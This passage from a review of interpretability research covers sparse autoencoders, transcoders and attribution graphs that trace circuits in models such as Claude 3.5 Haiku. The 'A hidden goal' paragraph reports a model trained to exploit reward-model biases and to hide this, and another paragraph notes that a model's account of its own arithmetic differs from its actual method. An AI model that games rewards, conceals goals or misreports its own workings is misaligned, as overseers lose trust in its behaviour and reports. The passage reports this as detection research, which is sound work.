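Other supporters have been more cautious. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They took no position, although they thought their results hinted that models are really made of features. Even if learned features are just a convenient description, they would be better units than neurons if people could understand them more easily and use them to predict what the model does.

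### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of these dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. It describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose the vector $x$ has $n$ numbers and the dictionary has $M$ directions, with $M$ usually larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues' version has three steps:

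1. The encoder subtracts a bias $b_d$ from $x$, multiplies by a matrix $W_e$ and adds a second bias $b_e$. This gives $M$ numbers, one for each learned feature.
2. A ReLU turns these numbers into the values $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$. The learned features with values above zero are active.
3. The decoder multiplies each value $f_i$ by that feature's direction $d_i$, a vector of length one, and adds everything up to rebuild the original: $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$.

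Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the average of

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activity and so pushes most values to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the values tiny and the directions long.

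Like the output step of the toy model in the previous section, the encoder computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Stronger methods of sparse coding search for the best combination of features separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these and chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot access, since the model's MLP layers read their input much as an SAE does.

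The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and, through $\lambda$, roughly how many learned features are active on a typical input. A larger dictionary has room for rarer features. Allowing more features to be active on each input improves the reconstruction but makes each description longer. During training, some units stop activating on any input, and these dead units waste space in the dictionary. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues looked for units that had been inactive for 12,500 steps and reset them to match inputs the SAE reconstructed poorly.

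It is hard to tell whether an SAE has worked. Bricken and colleagues found no single satisfactory measure, and in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field still had not agreed on one.

### What TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs fix

The L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate feature activations. Suppose the bias is zero and the activation vector is exactly $a$ times one dictionary direction. The SAE minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, below the true value $a$. This happens because one penalty controls both which features are active and how strongly.

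TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for this purpose in 2024, separate the two. They keep the $K$ largest values and set the rest to zero, so they need no L1 penalty and the researcher can choose the number of active features directly. The limit $K$ is the same for every input, however simple or complicated.

JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, let the number of active features vary. Each unit learns its own threshold and sets values below it to zero, leaving higher values unchanged. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their values, so shrinking a feature's value doesn't lower the penalty unless the feature turns off. Because the count changes in jumps, ordinary training has no gradient to follow, so the developers approximate one. McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as a slight improvement on the alternatives.

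Matryoshka SAEs are designed to preserve general features in large dictionaries. Because SAEs are trained to use few features at once, an SAE may use one specific feature in place of a general and a specific one together. General features may then split into narrower ones, or fail to activate where a narrower one takes over, which researchers call absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries. The smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own, which favors general features, and the larger ones add detail. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that, on artificial data with a known hierarchy of features, standard SAEs absorbed the general features and nested dictionaries reduced this absorption. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for their SAEs but listed its effect on splitting as an open question.

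### A one-layer model in detail

*Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 report by Bricken and colleagues, gives the most detailed early evidence for learned features. The team studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 learned features, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096. In a model this small, the MLP layer's output feeds almost directly into the logits, so they could calculate from the weights which next tokens each learned feature makes more likely.

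One learned feature seemed to respond to Arabic script. This was a convenient case because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard for encoding text, so a program can recognise them. The team tested the feature in several ways:

- **Specificity**: Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was only 25 per cent where the feature was barely active and 98 per cent where its value was above 5.
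- **Sensitivity**: the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a program's estimate of whether the text was Arabic script. It missed some cases, such as the prefix "al-", where another learned feature was active instead.
- **Downstream effect**: the weights showed that the feature promotes tokens used in Arabic script. When the team set it to zero, the model became worse at predicting those tokens. They also fixed it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the resulting text fitted their interpretation.

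The feature's direction had sizeable contributions from 27 neurons, and no single neuron corresponded to it. The neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would have had little chance of noticing the feature.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked this feature and a few others because they were easy to test. To assess typical features, team member Adam Jermyn rated 162 learned features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored how confidently he could interpret each one, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted the activations and the effects on the logits. The examples covered the full range of activation, because many neurons look as if they have one meaning when a person sees only their strongest responses. The median learned feature scored 12 out of 14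 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he could not suggest an interpretation. The difference is very large, but it is based on one author's ratings. The comparison also left out the 460 learned features, out of 4,096, that were never or almost never active.

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This increased the model's loss by 21 per cent as much as removing the activations did, so by this measure the dictionary accounted for 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary reached 94.5 per cent. The researchers warned against reading too much into these percentages, because explaining each further bit of the loss may take a growing number of rare features.

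The dictionaries also contained distinctions that nobody had thought to look for. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one feature for it, and the one with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The team couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to those containing readable text. In the indirect object study, by contrast, Wang and colleagues could separate two signals only because they suspected that both existed. A method that helps researchers find hypotheses as well as test them would remove one of the main obstacles to circuit work.

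Some learned features could also be described as steps in a process. One was active on the capital letters in programming names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE and promoted an underscore, and another was active on the underscore and promoted more capitals. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the first feature affects the second only through the text the model writes, so the pair is not a circuit in the usual sense.

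### From small models to commercial ones

A one-layer model may be unusually easy to describe in this way, because its features affect the logits almost linearly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two deeper models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and trained SAEs mostly on the residual stream. To score a learned feature, they had GPT-4 read passages on which it was active and write a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

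On average, learned features scored higher than single coordinates of the stream, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage was clear in the early layers of the smaller model but had almost disappeared by the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues thought that features in later layers might be easier to describe by their effects on the output, which this scoring method doesn't consider. Many individual scores were low. For example, the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

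The group then returned to the indirect object task. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence, replaced the values of some learned features with their values from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the second sentence. They got the same effect by changing fewer learned features than principal components, with a smaller total change to the activations. The information relevant to the task was therefore more concentrated in the learned features.

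The same experiments exposed two weaknesses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. When they varied the sparsity penalty, the reconstruction error changed smoothly, with no bend in the curve to indicate a correct number of active features. They considered this some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition, which would count against the view that learned features are the model's real units.

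Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 learned features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, and that training it might cost more than training the model itself. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to GPT-4, which showed that SAEs could be trained on large commercial models. Their dictionaries reached tens of millions of learned features, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues noted in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). In a review table, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues classed Templeton and colleagues' evidence for interpretability as qualitative.

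Several groups have since published dictionaries that anyone can use. *Llama Scope* (2024) provided 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a model with 70 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have between 16,000 and a million learned features and were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active features per token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions, and uses a public dataset so that others can repeat the training.

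The developers' commitment to SAEs varies. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) call SAEs valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it, but also unwieldy. Even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the activations over a whole conversational turn before training the SAE. A language model judge preferred the resulting features as a full description of the turn in 77 per cent of comparisons. However, they were worse at identifying one turn among ten, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for ordinary features.

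### Why sparse coding might recover the true features

A dictionary can be easy to interpret and still differ from the features that the model uses. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues combined results from several fields into an argument that sparse coding can recover the right ones. Suppose that $N$ underlying variables, such as which objects are in a picture, determine the data, and that a layer of the network has $M$ dimensions. The argument has three steps:

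1. The layer represents the variables linearly. Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under a particular model of how the data arise, a classifier with the lowest possible loss represents the underlying variables through a linear map.
2. Sparse coding can undo the linear map. If at most $K$ variables are active at once, it recovers them with high probability when $M$ exceeds a constant times $K \log(N/K)$, the bound from the previous section for reading features by any method.
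3. Researchers can check the result by its interpretability. Nobody knows the true variables for a real model, but a unit that responds to elephants should be easier to understand than one that responds to both elephants and balls.

The bound in the second step is encouraging. For a million features with 100 active at once, $K \log(N/K)$ is about 920, and the residual streams of current models have thousands of dimensions, though the unknown constant could change this comparison. Klindt and colleagues also gave a small demonstration of linearity in an image model, where the activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball were close to the sum of the activations for each alone.

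The linearity theorem requires $M = N$, a serious limitation that the 2025 version of the paper acknowledges. In that case there are enough dimensions for every variable, and there is no superposition. The theorem therefore makes linear representation more plausible in general but doesn't establish it where sparse coding is needed. A pure sum of features also omits which features belong to the same object. "A blue triangle and a red square" and "a blue square and a red triangle" contain the same four features, so a network that only added them up could not tell the two scenes apart.

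The recovery step also has conditions, even when the dictionary is already known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard one based on the dictionary's spark, which is the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than $2K$, a description with $K$ active features is the only one with $K$ or fewer active features.

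The pentagon from the previous section has a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. That is enough to identify one active feature but not two. When features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, their sum is exactly 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so no method could use the activations alone to distinguish this case from a weakly active feature 2. Real layers have far more dimensions, but calculating the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so researchers cannot simply check the condition.

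In practice, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have to learn the dictionary of features from data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. For example, if "elephant" and "trunk" always occurred together, an SAE could represent them as one feature without losing any reconstruction accuracy.

Finally, the guarantees apply to sparse coding in general, while SAEs use a simplified form of it. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that the simple encoder of an SAE cannot achieve the best possible recovery. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also suggests that the encoder is not expressive enough, and says researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow unique recovery. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) does cite a proof by Cui and colleagues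 that SAEs recover extremely sparse features if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. But at most $2M$ directions can meet that condition in $M$ dimensions, and supporters of the superposition hypothesis expect many more features than that.

Bricken and colleagues regarded the SAE's weak encoder as an advantage, because it should find only features the model itself can extract. If a layer uses each feature through a single weighted sum and a nonlinear function, an SAE should miss little that matters. But if models decode some features over several layers, finding them may require a stronger encoder. The theory makes it reasonable to look for true features with sparse coding, but it cannot guarantee that a particular dictionary contains them, so the case for features depends mainly on experiments.

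### The evidence supporters rely on

Supporters point to the interpretability of learned features, their effects on the model's output and their recurrence across models. The evidence on interpretability is older than SAEs. Klindt and colleagues describe studies that asked people to find an intruder added to a list of words that a unit responded to. In a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues, people were right 57 per cent of the time for ordinary word vectors and 71 per cent for sparse versions of them. In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, they were right 46 per cent of the time with a standard method and 92 per cent with sparse coding. Since then, automated scoring has mostly replaced human judges, and high scores have become less convincing. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully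 trained ones on several such tests.

Effects on the output are stronger evidence, because an SAE learns only from activations, not from what the model does with them. If a learned feature that responds to Arabic text also makes the model write Arabic, the SAE's training did not directly produce that match. Bricken and colleagues found signs of such matches across the dictionary when they gave Claude a description of when a feature was active and asked which tokens the feature would promote. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for learned features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar match in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed its learned features for Texas and activated those for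 California.

To test whether features recur across models, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random start and learned a separate dictionary for it. They matched each learned feature in the first model to the feature in the second with the most similar activity on the same text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and for the Arabic feature it was 0.91. But the two Arabic features' effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23. Both promoted Arabic tokens, but their small effects on all other tokens were mostly unrelated, which the team attributed to interference between overlapping features.

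Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found a related pattern in vision. Different networks usually looked more alike when they compared sparse codes instead of neurons, and the measured alignment between networks and brains also increased. This would be expected if networks learn similar features but spread them differently across their neurons. It is weaker evidence that the networks compute with those features, because networks trained on similar data could also share patterns from that data. Bricken and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and training text, and called this the most minimal form of universality one could hope for.

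## How circuits are rebuilt from features

Even an accurate list of features does not explain how a model computes one feature from others. Researchers therefore kept looking for circuits after they adopted learned features, but used those features as the nodes instead of attention heads and neurons. *Zoom In* had defined circuits as connected features in 2020, so this was partly a return to the original definition.

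### Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked with Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer. An SAE never rebuilds an activation vector exactly, so they kept the remainder as an error term $\epsilon$:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \epsilon.$$

The two sides are equal, so rewriting the activations this way doesn't change the model's output. Each feature value $f_i$ and each error term, at each token position, can then be a node in a circuit.

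To find the nodes that matter, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the first prompt but the node takes its value from the second. Wang and colleagues had made similar substitutions for attention heads, but a separate run for every learned feature would take far too long. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead:

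$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}}),$$

where $a$ is the node's activation. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. It treats $m$ as changing along a straight line, which is inaccurate in some early parts of the model, so the group used gradients at ten points between the two values.

They tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison is biased towards features, because each error node counts as one node but stands for a whole vector that nobody can interpret. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

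The circuit they examined in most detail handles sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry that information to the end of the clause, and others promote singular or plural verbs. The circuit had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but it recovered only 21 per cent of the model's performance, a limitation that Shi and colleagues also note.

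The group's other experiment tested whether such a circuit is useful. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. The circuit behind its answers contained 67 learned features. Marks and colleagues examined them, judged 55 irrelevant to profession (many promoted words associated with women) and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, where 50 per cent accuracy at predicting gender means that the classifier ignores it.

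| Classifier | Accuracy for profession (%) | Accuracy for gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 |

A person could choose the 55 features by understanding what each one responded to, without labels that separated gender from profession. The group tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to select neurons, the result was worse than with features.

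They also automated the search, grouping similar predictions to identify thousands of behaviours and producing circuits for them. Some groups combined several mechanisms. In one, the model predicted the next item in a sequence partly with general features for succession and partly with narrow induction features for patterns such as "A3 … A".

### Transcoders

Gradient estimates describe one input, or an average over several. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted connections that hold for every input, and argued that SAEs cannot provide them across an MLP layer. An SAE describes a model's activations at one point. With one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, the features of the first still affect those of the second through the layer's neurons.

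Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1)$, where $u$ and $v$ are features that are either 0 or 1. Switching on $u$ raises the neuron's activation by 1 if $v$ is 1, but has no effect if $v$ is 0. So no fixed number describes the connection from $u$ to whatever the neuron affects. This difficulty arises with just one neuron, and a typical SAE feature depends on a great many.

A transcoder replaces the layer's computation instead of describing its activations. It takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

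$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

A transcoder differs from an ordinary SAE only in its training target. It is an MLP layer, but much wider than the original, and few of its units are active at once. In the example, one unit could represent "$u$ and $v$", with the nonlinear step inside the unit.

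Between a unit in one layer's transcoder and a unit in a later one, the direct path runs along the residual stream, where layers only add. Let $d_i$ be the direction that the earlier unit writes and $e_j$ the direction that the later unit reads. Setting aside normalisation, the earlier unit contributes

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the later unit's input. The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the text. The dot product is a virtual weight and depends only on the trained weights. If it is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing. For connections between token positions, there is another factor that depends on the text, namely how strongly an attention head attends from one position to the other.

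Because the weights are fixed, researchers can interpret a unit without looking at text that activates it. For one unit in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate it. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the unit responds to certain European surnames, mainly Polish ones. An experiment on a few sentences could show that Polish surnames activate a unit, but not whether English surnames also would.

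The researchers also compared 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which method had produced each feature. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In this small test, the transcoder's simpler connections did not make its features harder to understand. But the connections describe only the transcoder exactly, and the transcoder approximates the model's MLP layer.

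### Tracing a circuit on one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined transcoders with error nodes and applied the method to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They began by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

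$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

The reason for this design is that a feature often persists through many layers. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, separate transcoders tend to learn such a feature again at each layer, so a graph shows one computation as several nodes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. In a pair of graphs for one prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. But the shorter graph can hide real interactions, such as the Copenhagen and Denmark features that the separate transcoders had shown reinforcing each other from layer to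 layer.

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

The researchers then substituted the transcoder for every MLP layer, which produced a "replacement model". The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the researchers had chosen prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, still gives this figure as the measure of how far the substitution falls short.

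Explaining a model that disagrees with the original half the time would be of limited use, so Ameisen and colleagues built a separate "local" version for each prompt. They ran the original model, recorded which positions each head attended to and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, and held these fixed. They then added the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs as error nodes. The local version reproduces all the original's activations and logits exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever is missing, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the prediction.

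With these quantities fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The researchers could therefore draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

$$C_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path between them, including paths through attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one cannot go back any further.

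Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the group scaled the absolute values of the edges into each node to sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ gives the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning kept the nodes with the most influence on the output. It typically removed nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent. The influence calculation also estimates how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes. In graphs for one example prompt, this "replacement score" was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

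A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so a person groups those that play the same role. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

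The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing features while the model ran. They usually reversed the sign of a group's activations and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Over many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the earlier feature, but its predictions were much less accurate many layers later.

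The same procedure works with neurons as nodes, but Ameisen and colleagues obtained better scores with transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in most transcoder graphs, about 40 per cent or more of the late-layer features correspond to single neurons.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, introduced the method with the Dallas example from the previous section, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The model might identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

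In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas features together activated "say Austin", which raised the logit of "Austin". The graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that worked alongside the two-step route.

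If this account is right, suppressing one branch should leave the other mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

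The swap that made the model answer "Sacramento" used the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps worked for some places that are not American states but needed larger changes to the activations, perhaps because the features for those places fit the circuit less well.

Some agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer. These changes are good evidence that Texas is an intermediate step, but they do not measure how much the shortcut contributes.

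### Other behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku

**Planning a rhyme.** Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line, and influenced words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the dictionary missed them.

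Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a feature as planning only if it both caused a later word and changed the words leading up to it. One test was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model did this reliably. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying the corresponding features by five in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. The poem example in Claude is therefore good evidence that one model can plan this far ahead, but not that such planning is common.

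When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

Ameisen and colleagues explained why the second route needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total passes a threshold, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two operands. Such a feature would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs of problems use the same four numbers in the same positions, so the feature's combined input is the same for each pair. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, the total for 1 + 3 or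 2 + 4 must pass it too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the "lookup table" features for pairs of digits provide.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final digit 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected if the model were adding 6 to 6. The pair feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Swapping it for the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

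When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit were active in all three languages. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model produce a suitable synonym in each language. The synonym features needed six times their normal activation, which suggests that the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

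**Declining to answer.** In conversations, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. The model declined to say which sport the invented "Michael Batkin" plays, but it named one when the researchers activated the features for known answers. The same features were weakly active when the model wrongly credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper. It had apparently recognised his name but lacked information about what he had written. The researchers expected that activating features for unknown names would stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan, but it did not. Attribution graphs show only active features by default, so the researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find this circuit.

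**A hidden goal.** Another group had trained a version of the model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. The training also discouraged the model from revealing this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversational format. One bias gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. In one example, suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent.

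These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other groups have since obtained similar results on small open models, helped by a public library introduced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organisations report that these replications produced generally sensible graphs, though error nodes often blocked the trace. They compare a graph to a record of one run of a program. It can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Virtual weights between features could in principle describe the whole program, but overlapping features produce many connections that never matter in practice.

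### Bringing attention back in

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information a head moves but not why it attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph showed only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues had already worked out in 2021 how induction heads find the right position, which the graph does not show.

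In Anthropic's July 2025 research updates, Chris Olah restated that explanation in terms of features. For any feature X of a token, a previous token head turns X at one position into a feature prev(X) at the next, meaning "the previous token had X". The induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one. Its OV circuit then turns any feature Y at that earlier position into say(Y), which promotes Y in the output. In the earlier example of "Dursley", X is "Durs" and Y is "ley". The description extends beyond single tokens because X and Y can be any features these circuits connect.

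In the same month, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, measured such matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A head's score multiplies the residual stream at two positions, so writing each as a sum of features splits the score into pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} f_p(i)\, f_q(j)\; d_p^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_q + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

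Here $f_p(i)$ is the value of feature $p$ at the position that attends, and $f_q(j)$ is the value of feature $q$ at the position it might attend to. The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend from $i$ to $j$. Finding the heads responsible for an edge is harder, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. But this gave up linear connections through the MLP layers, which had been the main reason for using transcoders.

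For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found heads that copied information about "Aunt" onto the token "Sally". Other heads, at the second "Aunt", then searched for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. This resembles Olah's scheme but relies on the words' meaning as well as an exact match. Removing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the second group's attention scores made the model predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally". The researchers had to alter 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this result, because later heads compensated, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

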